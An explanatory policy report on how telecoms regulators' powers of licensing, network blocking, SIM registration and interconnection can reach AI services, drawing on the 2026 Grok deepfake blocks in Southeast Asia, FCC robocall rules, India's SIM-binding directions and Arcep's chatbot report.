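# Can telecoms regulators control AI services? Licensing, blocking, SIM registration and interconnection

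## How telecoms rules can touch an AI service

Telecoms regulators are public bodies that license companies to run mobile networks or sell internet access, set the conditions of those licences, and supervise the networks. Many can also order internet providers to block a website or an app, make phone companies check the identity of SIM card buyers, and set the terms on which networks exchange calls and data. Lawmakers wrote most of these powers with telephone companies in mind.

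An AI service is an AI system that a company offers to users over a network, such as a chatbot, an image generator or a programming interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The company seldom holds a telecoms licence in the countries where its users live, but it depends on companies that do. In January 2026, authorities in Indonesia and Malaysia used that dependence to cut off access to Grok, the chatbot and image generator of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

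Telecoms regulators have four levers that bear on AI. Each works mainly on companies inside the regulator's own country.

| Lever | What the regulator does | Sanction behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator licensing | Gives a company permission to run a network or sell connections, with conditions attached | Fines, stricter conditions, suspension, loss of the licence |
| Network blocking | Orders internet providers to stop their customers from reaching a service | Fines, or action against the licence of a provider that ignores the order |
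| SIM registration | Makes operators link every SIM card to an identified person | Suspension of the number, and penalties for operators that skip the check |
| Interconnection rules | Sets the terms on which networks hand calls and data to each other | Disconnection: other networks must refuse the company's traffic |

Some governments also require online services, including foreign ones, to register before serving local users. Their main threat against a foreign company that doesn't register is to block its service, so enforcing the requirement depends largely on the power to block.

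### A prompt on its way to a data centre

This section follows a prompt from a user in Delhi to a chatbot with servers in the United States. India is a useful example because its Department of Telecommunications rewrote the licensing rules in the summer of 2026 and had to decide which types of company need permission, and for what.

The phone sends the prompt by radio to a mobile operator, which needs a licence (India now calls it an authorisation). According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), the rules of 24 June require providers of mobile access, internet and long-distance service to keep their network data in India. Access, internet and international long-distance providers must also build in equipment for lawful interception, and an operator that does not have it ready to demonstrate within 15 days of launch risks immediate suspension. Mobile operators must also identify their users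 biometrically under a notification of 21 August (Corpseed, *DoT notifies biometric user identification*, 2026). A business that passes a phone to another employee has three working days to tell the operator and seven to get the new user's biometrics checked (Department of Telecommunications, *Instructions to be specified on the portal*, 2026).

Encryption prevents the operator from reading a prompt, but the operator can still see roughly which service the phone is contacting. A regulator can therefore order the operator to block all traffic to a chatbot, but not to block only the harmful requests, whatever technique the operator uses. The regulator has more precise control where the operator itself distributes the AI service. Phone companies have begun to bundle AI assistants with their plans, free or at a discount, as an article on Magzter describes, and a regulator could in principle attach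 licence conditions to the bundle.

The prompt passes from the operator to a long-distance carrier and a submarine cable. The carrier also needs an authorisation, and the regulator can impose interception duties and blocking orders on it, as it does on the mobile operator. The carrier must also keep network data in India, but this duty comes with the licence, so it covers the carrier's records of the connection and not the copy of the prompt that the AI company keeps in the United States.

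Many online services put a content delivery network (CDN) in front of their own machines. A CDN is a company that receives and forwards traffic for thousands of websites through servers in many countries. Its nearest server may well be in India, in which case the prompt reaches the CDN before it reaches the cable. In July 2026 the department created six kinds of network authorisation, including ones for internet exchanges and satellite gateways, but none for CDNs. In the summary by Khaitan & Co (2026), CDNs appear only as companies that a licensed internet exchange may connect with. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), which advises the department, had recommended in November 2022 that CDNs register through a simple online form, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *TRAI suggests simple registration of CDN firms with DoT* (2022).

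A regulator can fine a CDN that has no licence. Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, fined the American CDN Cloudflare €14.25 million on 29 December 2025 for failing to block under Piracy Shield, the country's scheme against pirated streams. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* (2026) records that a court in Lazio upheld the fine in full on 24 June 2026. heise online's *Cloudflare record fine* explains that AGCOM claims authority over foreign companies if people in Italy use their services. Cloudflare's *Standing up for the open Internet* objects that the scheme lets a few private rightsholders force worldwide infrastructure companies to block large parts of the internet without oversight or due process. The case was about piracy, and an Italian order against an AI service would need its own legal basis. But the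 case shows that a regulator can make demands of a company several steps beyond the last licence holder, at least if that company has enough business in the country for the fine to matter.

It is unclear whether the data centre where the model runs would need a telecoms licence, even if it were in India. India's new category for cloud providers covers the hosting of telecoms equipment, and Khaitan & Co's lawyers write that other hosting "would require separate assessment". If the data centre is abroad, the regulator can only address the AI company as a business with local users. Malaysia's regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January 2026 demanding safeguards on Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026). Indonesia's ministry relied on its own 2020 regulation, which requires online services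 to ensure that their systems do not contain or spread prohibited content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026). If the company ignores the regulator, the regulator has to order the internet providers it licenses to block the service.

Two things lie outside the journey. One is the training of the model, which happened long before anyone in Delhi typed anything, usually in another country, and which involves no telecoms service to the public. A telecoms regulator has no say over the training data or the safety tests. The other is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, running on the user's own machine. A block can hinder the download, which is network traffic like any other, but after that the prompt never leaves the computer and there is no operator to instruct.

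In *Censorship Chokepoints*, Zhang and Sastry (2025) describe an older way of sorting internet controls, by whether they apply on the user's device, in the network or at the server. Telecoms powers apply to the network but sometimes extend to the device. Zhang and Sastry cite South Korea, which in 2015 made telecoms companies install a filtering app on phones sold to people under 19. That rule operated through licensed operators' shops, and it is hard to see an equivalent for a laptop that runs an open-weight model.

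### A phone call with an AI voice

The second journey runs through the telephone network, where the regulator has much more control. Suppose a fraudster in the United States wants to ring thousands of pensioners using software that speaks in a cloned voice. The fraudster needs phone numbers and access to the network, and can buy both from a dialling platform. The platform passes each call to an originating carrier, which sends it through one or more intermediate carriers to the carrier that serves the pensioner's phone.

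In the US, a company needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry phone or data services across state lines or abroad. Hogan Lovells' *FCC targets equipment testing and telecom licenses* explains that the FCC has granted most carriers the domestic permission automatically since 1999. The FCC has stronger control through its Robocall Mitigation Database. Every company that handles calls must file an entry stating who owns it and how it keeps illegal calls off its network, and carriers may accept calls only from listed companies. The database held over 11,000 filings in July 2026, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

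The originating carrier must know its customers, and an intermediate carrier must take reasonable steps to make sure that the company handing it calls is not a source of large volumes of illegal ones. Every carrier along the path must commit to answering within 24 hours when investigators ask where a call came from. Caller authentication helps show whether the number on the screen is genuine. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive KYC obligations for originating providers* (2026) reports that the FCC has proposed a base fine of $2,500 for each call where a carrier has failed to check its customer. At that rate, the fine for ten thousand calls would be $25 million.

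The dialling platform is the part of the chain closest to the AI. In its July 2026 notice, the FCC took the view that dialling platforms, cloud providers and call centres count as voice service providers to the extent that they provide calls over the public telephone network using North American numbers, and asked for comments. On that reading, a company that sells AI agents that phone people could come under the FCC's rules, but one that sells only the synthetic voice, without phone numbers or a connection to the network, would not.

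These controls are weaker for calls from abroad. The FCC cannot license a carrier in another country, but it can forbid American carriers to accept calls showing US numbers from a foreign carrier that is not in the database. The FCC calls this effect on foreign companies "indirect". It also suspects that some foreign carriers set up a nominal American office, sometimes just a hosted server or a shared address, to pass as domestic. Fraudsters can avoid the telephone network entirely by calling victims through a messaging app, where these carriers' duties do not apply.

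The strongest sanction on this path is disconnection, which the FCC uses. On 2 September 2026 it removed 14 companies from the Robocall Mitigation Database and gave every provider on US networks two days to begin blocking their calls (FCC, 2026). It had first ordered the 14 to correct their filings and show cause why it should not remove them. In August 2025 it had removed more than 1,200 companies at once, according to the law-firm alert *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*. The order works because it binds the providers that would otherwise carry the offender's calls, and they have licences and businesses to lose. A blocking order against a foreign chatbot has the same structure.

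On 30 April 2026 the FCC (2026) proposed barring carriers from interconnecting, without its approval, with companies on its Covered List, a register of suppliers it treats as a threat to national security. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026), the ban could extend to data centres that those companies own. That would give the FCC some control at the data centre, the point on a prompt's route where licensing stops, but only over data centres owned by listed companies and only through the carriers that connect to them.

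SIM registration puts callers at risk as well as carriers. India's government can order the suspension of a phone number without notice, according to Mondaq's *DoT notifies amended rules for telecom cybersecurity*. Under a draft that TRAI issued in 2026, an operator whose spam detection flags a caller could have to cut off every connection in that person's name, even those never used for spam (PSU Watch, *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts*, 2026). Such a rule depends on an accurate register because it punishes whoever's name is on the SIM.

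### What an order is for

Orders that look the same can have different purposes. A regulator may want to reduce use of a service, get the provider to change it, or reduce misuse of AI, such as fraud or sexual deepfakes.

Malaysia blocked Grok to change the provider's behaviour. The regulator said that access would stay shut until effective safeguards were in place (Fortune, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026), and it lifted the block after X, the social network that carries Grok, confirmed that it had put them in place (The Vibes, *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*). The number of Malaysians who got round the block in the meantime is therefore a poor measure of the order's success, though it would be the right measure for a permanent ban. The American call rules aim only at misuse, so they would succeed if fraud fell, even if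 more people than ever used synthetic voices.

A measure can also achieve one aim without achieving another. A block that some users get around can still push a provider to change its service if it fears losing most of its users in the country. A provider can fix its image generator while the people who made deepfakes with it switch to another one, perhaps an open-weight model on their own computers.

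### Agencies and ministries

Some telecoms regulators, such as Ofcom in Britain and Arcep in France, operate at arm's length from the government of the day. Congress designed the FCC to do the same. Other regulators are ministries, such as Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) and India's Department of Telecommunications. A minister can often write a rule and apply it without a vote of commissioners. Komdigi suspended Grok on 10 January 2026 under a regulation it had issued itself, while Britain responded to the same scandal by opening an investigation.

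Ministries do not always act quickly, though. India's department published its draft rules for the main telecoms services in September 2025 and the final ones nine months later. It acts much faster once a rule is in force. On 22 October 2025 it extended its cyber security rules to any unlicensed company that identifies its customers by phone number (SCC Online, *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Amendment Rules, 2025*). Five weeks later it directed companies of this kind to make their apps stop working if the user's SIM card is not in the phone (Verghese, Gupta and Gupta, *India's SIM-binding mandate*, 2026).

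Independent agencies show a similar split. The FCC needed to give only two days' notice to cut off the 14 call carriers, because the rule already existed and the companies had already had a chance to respond. Changing the rule requires a published proposal and two rounds of comments. Malaysia's regulator, which is a commission and not a ministry, went from first notice to block in eight days. So it probably matters more whether the law already lets the regulator order a block without a hearing or a court than whether the regulator is a ministry. However, a ministry can more easily write itself such a law.

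In the United States, FCC chairman Brendan Carr told lawmakers in December 2025 that the FCC "is not an independent agency", and the word "independent" disappeared from its website during the hearing, according to Raw Story's *'Something out of 1984'*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that President Trump had lawfully dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The case was about a different commission, but FCC commissioner Anna Gomez said in *Gomez on SCOTUS Decision on Independent Federal Commissions* (2026) that the decision put at risk how Congress meant such agencies to work. The FCC still has to publish its proposals and take comments, but commissioners whom the president can dismiss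 at will may find it harder to refuse when the White House wants a particular company cut off.

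## Four views on using telecoms powers over AI services

Officials, researchers and companies disagree about whether governments should use telecoms powers on AI, and most take one of four positions. Some officials want to use the powers now, including to block services. Others want to use them to identify people and stop fraud while keeping online services running. A third group argues that blocking does little and harms bystanders. A fourth thinks telecoms regulators are the wrong bodies for the job. Most of these people were responding to a single case, and some of the strongest arguments come from disputes over messaging apps, phone calls and pirated football, so applying them to AI is an inference.

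### Use the powers now

A government with little power over a foreign AI company can still give orders to its own internet providers. Henry Aguda, the Philippine secretary of information and communications technology, made this case when he announced on 15 January 2026 that his government would block Grok. According to The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov't moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*, he said that the government did not need X's permission, given the content. He added that his department could not carry out the block itself, and that "all of the [internet service providers] would have to initiate the blocking".

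The Philippine officials also argued that a regulator should not wait for a company to keep its promises. Hours before Aguda spoke, X had announced measures to stop Grok undressing images of real people. Renato Paraiso, who ran the country's cybercrime centre, responded, "We cannot make decisions based on announcements" (Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026)). GMA News reported that, once the block was in place, Aguda said xAI had already asked him for a meeting and he was open to lifting the block immediately. On this view, a block is a way to open negotiations, and the government can easily lift it.

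Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said the country needed no new AI law: "Our laws are sufficient; what matters is enforcement and compliance" (Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026)). One of the laws he had in mind, the Communications and Multimedia Act, dates from 1998. The regulator objected to Grok itself rather than to particular images. X had pointed to its system for users to report abuse, but according to Bernama the regulator replied that this "failed to address the inherent risks" in how the tool was designed and run. Fahmi blocked only Grok, not the rest of X. He said he had given the instruction himself after reading the regulator's report, so the commission was less independent of its minister than its legal form suggests.

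Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, justified blocking Grok by appealing to the rights of people shown in sexual deepfakes, whereas objections to blocking usually appeal to the rights of users. She called making such images without consent "a serious violation of human rights, dignity and the safety of citizens" (Mohamed Shareef, *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States*). This is a strong argument, because avoiding Grok doesn't stop a stranger from using it to undress someone's photo. Her ministry also describes its powers in terms of sovereignty. In November 2025 it sent warning letters to 25 online services that had not registered, including OpenAI, and its director general Alexander Sabar called registration "a crucial instrument for ensuring Indonesia's digital sovereignty" (MLex, *Indonesia warns OpenAI, Cloudflare, 23 others over registration requirement*, 2025).

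Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, asks what a much smaller country could do. Indonesia has 275 million people and Malaysia 34 million, enough that a platform would notice losing those users. The Maldives has about 500,000, spread over 1,200 islands. Shareef recommends that small island states act together, since 39 of them could have more influence than any one alone. He wants each state to check in advance whether its regulator can issue binding orders to a platform, what it can do to a foreign company that ignores them, and whether the law defines AI-made images. He also suggests building identity checks for high-risk AI applications into national digital identity systems, so that a country depends less on the company's cooperation.

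His advice concedes that a provider loses less by ignoring a block in a small state than in a large one, though both can order a block equally quickly. Market size also depends on how widely people use a service, not only on population. Aguda said that Grok had a limited presence in the Philippines, where ChatGPT and Claude led. That made Grok easy for the government to block, and it is much less clear that any of these governments would block ChatGPT.

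Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, draws the broadest lesson, that "meaningful AI regulation does not need to wait for comprehensive frameworks". To explain why the Southeast Asian governments acted so quickly, Shareef notes that Indonesia and Malaysia are Muslim-majority countries whose laws against pornography gave them extra legal grounds. Trajano answers that the Philippines is mostly Catholic, and that other religious countries with similar problems did not act. She thinks all three governments were quick because they had already blocked pornography, gambling and the sale of illegal goods, and so had both the legal powers and the working routines. If she is right, the speed comes from years of blocking other things, which would worry opponents of blocking, and other governments can't simply copy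 it.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has a slower route to blocking. It can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must apply to a court to have a site blocked, and only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). The court must find the order proportionate. So the claim that a state can act in days is true of only some countries' laws. Whether a few weeks' delay is a drawback or a safeguard depends a good deal on how much one trusts the official who would otherwise decide alone.

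### Identify people and leave the services running

India's Department of Telecommunications has used its powers against fraud by issuing SIM-binding directions, which tie a messaging app to the SIM card in the phone. The department explained why in a press release quoted in The Week's *SIM-binding to plug security gap exploited in large-scale often crossborder digital frauds* (2025). A messaging account keeps working after its owner removes the SIM, lets it lapse or takes it abroad. A criminal overseas can therefore call victims from what looks like an Indian number, with nobody in India for the police to find. One common method is the "digital arrest", in which callers pose as police officers and keep victims on the line until they pay.

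The department put cyber-fraud losses in 2024 at more than 228 billion rupees, and called the directions a "proportionate measure to prevent misuse of telecom identifiers". Its best argument is that people already accept the rule in banking and payment apps, which widely use device binding and automatic logout to stop criminals taking over accounts (Department of Telecommunications, 2025). Customers can still use the app while travelling as long as the SIM stays in the phone. Nobody loses access to WhatsApp, and honest users lose only some convenience.

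None of this was about AI, and the figure for losses covers all kinds of cyber fraud. But the reasoning applies fairly well to a fraudster who uses a cloned voice on a messaging app. A rule about SIM cards works the same way whether the voice is real or synthetic, so enforcing it doesn't require detecting AI, which gets harder as the voices improve. The rule might also apply to AI services directly. Verghese and colleagues describe the directions as covering communication platforms that use Indian mobile numbers to identify their users, such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal. The underlying rules extend to other companies that identify customers by phone number, which seems to include a chatbot provider whose accounts use phone numbers. This is an interpretation of the rules, and the department has not announced that it will apply them this way.

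The FCC's rules on phone calls follow a similar logic, since they put duties on carriers while the firms that make voice software keep operating. The FCC's preference for pursuing callers and carriers is inferred from its regulation of calls, so it does not show that the FCC opposes blocking chatbots.

India also shows that one government department can hold this view while another acts against it. In June 2026 the large Indian operators blocked Telegram entirely, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores (Prokerala's *Indian telcos block Telegram; Apple and Google delist app following govt order* (2026)). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued the order under the Information Technology Act, after the National Testing Agency complained of channels selling fake exam papers before a medical entrance examination on 21 June. The restriction was to last until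 22 June. The ministry also told Telegram to switch off message editing in India until the end of the month, because people had used it to fabricate evidence of leaks.

The department had issued SIM-binding directions covering Telegram more than six months before. The government still cut off millions of users over fraud, probably because the exam was days away and it wanted to prevent the crime. Traceability helps the police after a crime, and identifying the culprits takes time.

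### Blocks do little and harm bystanders

Cloudflare has made the most detailed case against blocking, in its dispute over Italy's Piracy Shield. The company has an obvious interest, since it was fined. Under that system, media companies enter websites and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) in an online portal, and service providers must block them within 30 minutes. But thousands of websites can share one IP address, so a provider that blocks the address of a pirate stream also blocks every other website that uses it.

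Cloudflare reports that the system made tens of thousands of legitimate sites unreachable from Italy, including Ukrainian government sites for schools and research, and took Google Drive down for more than 12 hours. A University of Twente study of September 2025 found that the system routinely blocked lawful sites for months at a time. Cloudflare objects that no judge reviews the entries, the public can't see who requested them, and a wrongly blocked site has no effective way to complain. The European Commission also criticised the lack of oversight in a letter of June 2025.

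The problem of shared IP addresses also applies to AI services, because they run behind companies such as Cloudflare or on rented cloud machines. Blocking an IP address could hit unrelated sites, though providers can often reduce the damage by blocking a domain name instead. The complaint about private companies choosing the targets applies less, because public officials chose to block Grok. They named one service, and Malaysia's regulator wrote to X before the block. The Southeast Asian blocks involved more due process than Piracy Shield but less than a British court order.

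The other half of the objection is that blocks don't stop the people they are meant to stop. Trajano, who broadly supports what the three governments did, warns that one country acting alone may drive users to get round the restriction or push harmful content into less regulated places. Her warning is about AI, so it applies here more directly than arguments about piracy. A person set on making sexual deepfakes has more reason to get round a block than someone who used Grok to tidy up an email. A block that is easy to get round could therefore mainly stop harmless use.

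The weakness of blocking and the harm it does also make each other worse. Cloudflare writes that after Piracy Shield caused outages, the Italian authority extended it to DNS providers, which translate website names into IP addresses, and to VPNs, which let a user appear to be in another country. A regulator that finds people evading a block has a strong reason to target the tools they use, but many more people rely on those tools for ordinary privacy than for evasion. Critics who call a block useless and those who call it dangerous can therefore both be right, at different stages of the same policy.

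When a block is meant to make a provider change its service, officials have a good reply to the objection that people can get around it with a VPN. If the provider fixes its image generator, those people get the safer version too.

### Keep access open: Arcep's report on chatbots

France's telecoms regulator, Arcep, is instead mainly concerned that AI services may come to control what people can reach on the internet. It set out this argument in *Generative AI* (January 2026), after interviews with some fifty experts and tests by PEReN, a French state unit with expertise in digital platforms.

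The starting point is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, regardless of sender or content. The legal scholar Tim Wu popularised the term in 2003, and the European Union made the principle law in 2015 with the Open Internet Regulation, which Arcep has enforced in France since 2016. The aim was to stop companies that stand between users and the internet from making choices for them. In 2015 these were chiefly internet providers, which could slow down a rival's video service or block a calling app.

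Arcep thinks the power to choose has since spread to other companies. Operating systems, app stores, search engines and social networks now shape what people find, and Arcep was already arguing in 2018 that phones and other devices could undermine an open internet. Chatbots have more influence over what people find than search engines, which return a list for the user to pick from. A chatbot reads only some sources and writes a single answer, and people then click through less often. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, may also choose the shop, booking site or map, and commercial deals could influence those choices without the user knowing.

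Laure de La Raudière, who chairs Arcep, compares a chatbot to a newsagent who summarises the papers for you, then offers to order your train tickets and bring your lunch. This is convenient, but you no longer know which papers were on the shelf. She expects the internet to close "quietly and gradually".

The evidence for the gateway claim is good on adoption but more mixed on harm. In a French survey for 2024, 48% of respondents said that they used generative AI to search the web, and companies have since built assistants into browsers, phones and messaging apps. To examine how these tools use sources, PEReN put 800 questions to Mistral, Gemini and Perplexity, asked each question 20 times, and analysed 200,000 citations. Two of the three tools showed their sources without being asked, broken links rarely exceeded 10%, and the sources mostly supported the answers. However, asking for particular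 kinds of source made little difference to the results. PEReN tested the programming interfaces, not the apps that most people use, and did not test ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot.

Arcep also worries about markets. If readers stop visiting websites, publishers will earn less and may write less, and AI companies would eventually run short of human writing to train on. Companies that own a search engine, an operating system or a cloud business can give their own assistant the best position and refuse rivals the tools a good assistant needs. Arcep concedes that business models are still unsettled and that forecasts deserve caution.

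It makes six recommendations:

- Governments should reaffirm the open internet as a goal of digital and AI rules, in Europe and in international talks, and regulators should keep studying how AI affects it.
- AI companies and websites should agree on open technical protocols. A publisher could then allow its pages in search but refuse them for training, and a new online shop could work with every company's agent. Arcep also wants AI companies to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site tells automated visitors what to leave alone, and to use separate crawlers for separate purposes.
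- Publishers and creators should get fair terms. Arcep suggests small payments each time a crawler visits, and trusted intermediaries to help small firms get data. For news it points to the French rules for digital newsstands, which must accept publishers' requests on reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions.
- The authorities should use existing EU law. The Digital Markets Act, which puts duties on dominant platforms, could let users replace a built-in assistant with another, and give rival agents access to a platform's tools. The Data Act could make it easier to switch provider, and the Digital Services Act already makes very large platforms assess risks from the AI features they add.
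- Developers should make their services easier to check, with shared tests, access for independent researchers and marking of synthetic content. Public bodies can help by demanding openness when they buy AI, and smaller, specialised models deserve support because outsiders can assess them more easily.
- Users should be able to switch off AI features, choose whose assistant they get, and set the types of source it draws on. Personalisation and stored chat history should be off by default.

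Arcep (2026) repeated the warning in July in its annual report on the internet in France. It also proposed changing the Digital Markets Act to account for AI built into older services and to cover the largest cloud companies.

None of the six recommendations involves licensing or blocking chatbots, or registering SIM cards. Arcep does liken the dealings between AI companies and websites to interconnection between telecoms networks, and wants common standards for both. But it would rely mostly on competition and platform laws. It would give AI companies the kind of duty that internet providers already have, so that they can't abuse their position between the user and everyone else.

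Arcep's position on blocking AI services can only be inferred, because its proposals cover how chatbots affect access, not how governments restrict chatbots. A regulator whose job is to keep access open would be an awkward choice to restrict it, and a French internet provider that blocked a chatbot on its own initiative would have trouble reconciling that with the equal treatment rule. But the 2015 regulation does not let providers refuse blocking orders from courts or from public authorities with the necessary legal powers. The law that Arcep enforces would therefore allow a block like Indonesia's if French or EU law gave somebody the power to order it.

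### No authority, or a better one elsewhere

Another objection to telecoms powers is legal. A regulator can only do what the legislature has allowed, and telecoms laws mostly cover carrying messages, not the software that writes them. In the United States, the dispute is over how far the FCC's authority extends to AI. The objection would hold even if blocking worked perfectly, because a regulator that stretches an old power to a new subject makes a decision that the legislature has not made.

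The British response to Grok illustrates a practical version of this view, because authorities other than Ofcom could pursue the company for its design choices and users for the images. Ofcom noted that the country's data protection regulator was investigating both Grok's deployment and its development, including whether xAI had built in adequate safeguards. No telecoms order reaches development. From 6 February 2026 it also became a criminal offence to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. Ofcom's own online safety powers cover AI-generated content only within limits.

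Indonesia's ministry would answer that it could block a service and make demands about the product at the same time. When it blocked Grok under its 2020 regulation, it also summoned X to explain what technical measures the company would take, according to Antara. It did this without any power to inspect the model. That is a fair answer where the law is as broad as Indonesia's. The legal objection still applies to a regulator with narrower powers until the legislature changes the law.

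### Where the views part

Some of these positions are compatible. India both ties messaging accounts to SIM cards and blocks apps, and a country could adopt Arcep's proposals while policing phone calls. The legal objection is separate, because a court can rule on a regulator's authority without considering whether its orders work. The remaining disagreements depend on five questions that past cases can help answer.

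1. Does blocking make a foreign provider change its service? Officials in Southeast Asia bet that it does. Shareef's worry about small states suggests that the answer depends on how much the provider would lose.
2. How much AI use survives a block? If most users leave and only a determined few remain, a block at least reduces use. If the people who remain are mainly the ones doing harm, the critics have the better of the argument.
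3. Do licences and registration bring AI providers under local rules? Sabar sees registration as a tool of sovereignty, but a foreign company that ignores the duty may risk nothing worse than a block.
4. Do registered SIM cards curb the misuse of AI? India's case for binding accounts to SIM cards assumes that the name on the card leads to the criminal, and it needs fraud to fall by enough to justify identifying everyone else.
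5. Can carriers stop AI-made calls and cut off distrusted networks? The FCC's approach depends on carriers finding bad traffic, and on the companies they disconnect not returning under new names.

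## Does blocking make a foreign provider change its service?

Three governments blocked Grok in January 2026, and by 1 February all three had agreed to restore it after X and xAI made promises about image safeguards. The timing weakens the case that blocking changed the service, because X had sharply cut the number of images two days before the first block, when it was already under pressure from governments that could do it far more damage than Indonesia or Malaysia could. Brazil's fight with X in 2024 is better evidence that blocking works, because X gave in to demands that no other government was making.

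### The order of events

In late December 2025, a user could reply to a stranger's photo on X, ask Grok's account to undress the person, and get the result publicly in the same thread. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. It estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, sampled 20,000 images and estimated that 65% were sexualised images of women, men or children.

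Governments reacted within days. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, kept a log of what they did. Combined with the company's announcements, the order was as follows:

- 2 January: India's IT ministry sends X a formal notice, and Paris prosecutors say they will investigate.
- 3 January: Malaysia sends its first notice.
- 5 January: Ofcom contacts X and xAI, and gives them until 9 January to explain themselves. A European Commission spokesperson calls the images illegal.
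- 8 January: The Commission orders X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Malaysia sends its second notice. X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users.
- 9 January: Three US senators ask Apple and Google to enforce their app-store terms.
- 10 and 11 January: Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia.
- 12 January: Ofcom opens a formal investigation. A Brazilian consumer institute asks its government to suspend Grok.
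- 14 January: California opens an investigation. X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing.
- 16 January: The Philippine block begins, a day after Canada's privacy commissioner widened an investigation to cover xAI.

The Indian notice gave X 72 hours to report back, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). The article also mentions a Japanese inquiry and a warning from Italy's data protection authority.

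### Did the blocks cause the changes?

X put Grok's image tools behind a paywall before anyone blocked Grok. Some reports, including Nolan (2026), date the paywall to 9 January, which is still a day before Indonesia acted. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) describes it as a response to complaints from the EU, Britain, India and France. The paywall cost X very little, and according to one audit, it turned the feature into a source of income without dealing with the risk.

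Malaysia had also complained by then. X's replies, dated 7 and 9 January in Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026), relied on user reports, and the regulator had good reason to reject those replies. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual nude images to X. X removed none of the images reported through its nudity channel within three weeks, but quickly removed those reported as copyright violations.

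X announced its rule against undressing edits while two blocks were in force. On 14 January, four days after Indonesia acted, X said it had technical measures to stop the Grok account making such edits. It also said it would geoblock them by refusing requests from places where the images were illegal (PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). The geoblocking promise is the best sign that the blocks influenced X, since Indonesia and Malaysia were complaining about breaches of national law.

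But X faced a greater threat that week from Ofcom's investigation, which could lead to a fine based on its worldwide revenue and a court-ordered block in Britain. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok but not X, so X kept its users and advertising there. The blocks were also incomplete. Reporters found that Grok still answered prompts inside X and that its website partly worked. A company seems unlikely to redesign a product worldwide over so small a loss.

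The blocks could also have had an effect by making a ban elsewhere more believable. No country had cut off Grok before 10 January, and two days later a Brazilian group was asking for a block too. British ministers were already talking about a possible block, and the two existing ones may have made that threat more serious. This is plausible, but no public evidence confirms or refutes it.

The Philippine block can't have caused the 14 January changes, because it came after them. Bloomberg's *After Indonesia & Malaysia, Philippines moves to block Grok AI* (2026) reports that the National Telecommunications Commission sent the order to internet providers in a memorandum. The block did give the Philippines a chance to check xAI's safeguards, and it ended on 21 January after a technical assessment by several agencies. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes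 Renato Paraiso of the cybercrime centre: "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied."

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after its ministry and regulator met representatives of X. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator lifted the restriction based on X's explanations and "initial confirmation" that the measures were in place, and promised to keep monitoring.

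Indonesia kept its block on Grok longest, for 22 days. The ministry announced a conditional restoration on 1 February, as both The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026) confirm. ContentAsia's article, dated 26 January, mistakenly lists Indonesia among the countries that had already restored access.

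In return for unblocking Grok, the minister received a letter from X listing stronger technical protection, limits on certain features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for responding to incidents (ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*). Alexander Sabar of the ministry called the letter a basis for evaluation and threatened to block Grok again if X broke its commitments. But VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that X described these as steps it had already taken. If so, Indonesia did not obtain a change to the service, though it did obtain a written account of X's existing policy and a promise it could hold X to later, both of which a regulator might reasonably want.

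### What the promises were worth

The day before Malaysia lifted its block, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

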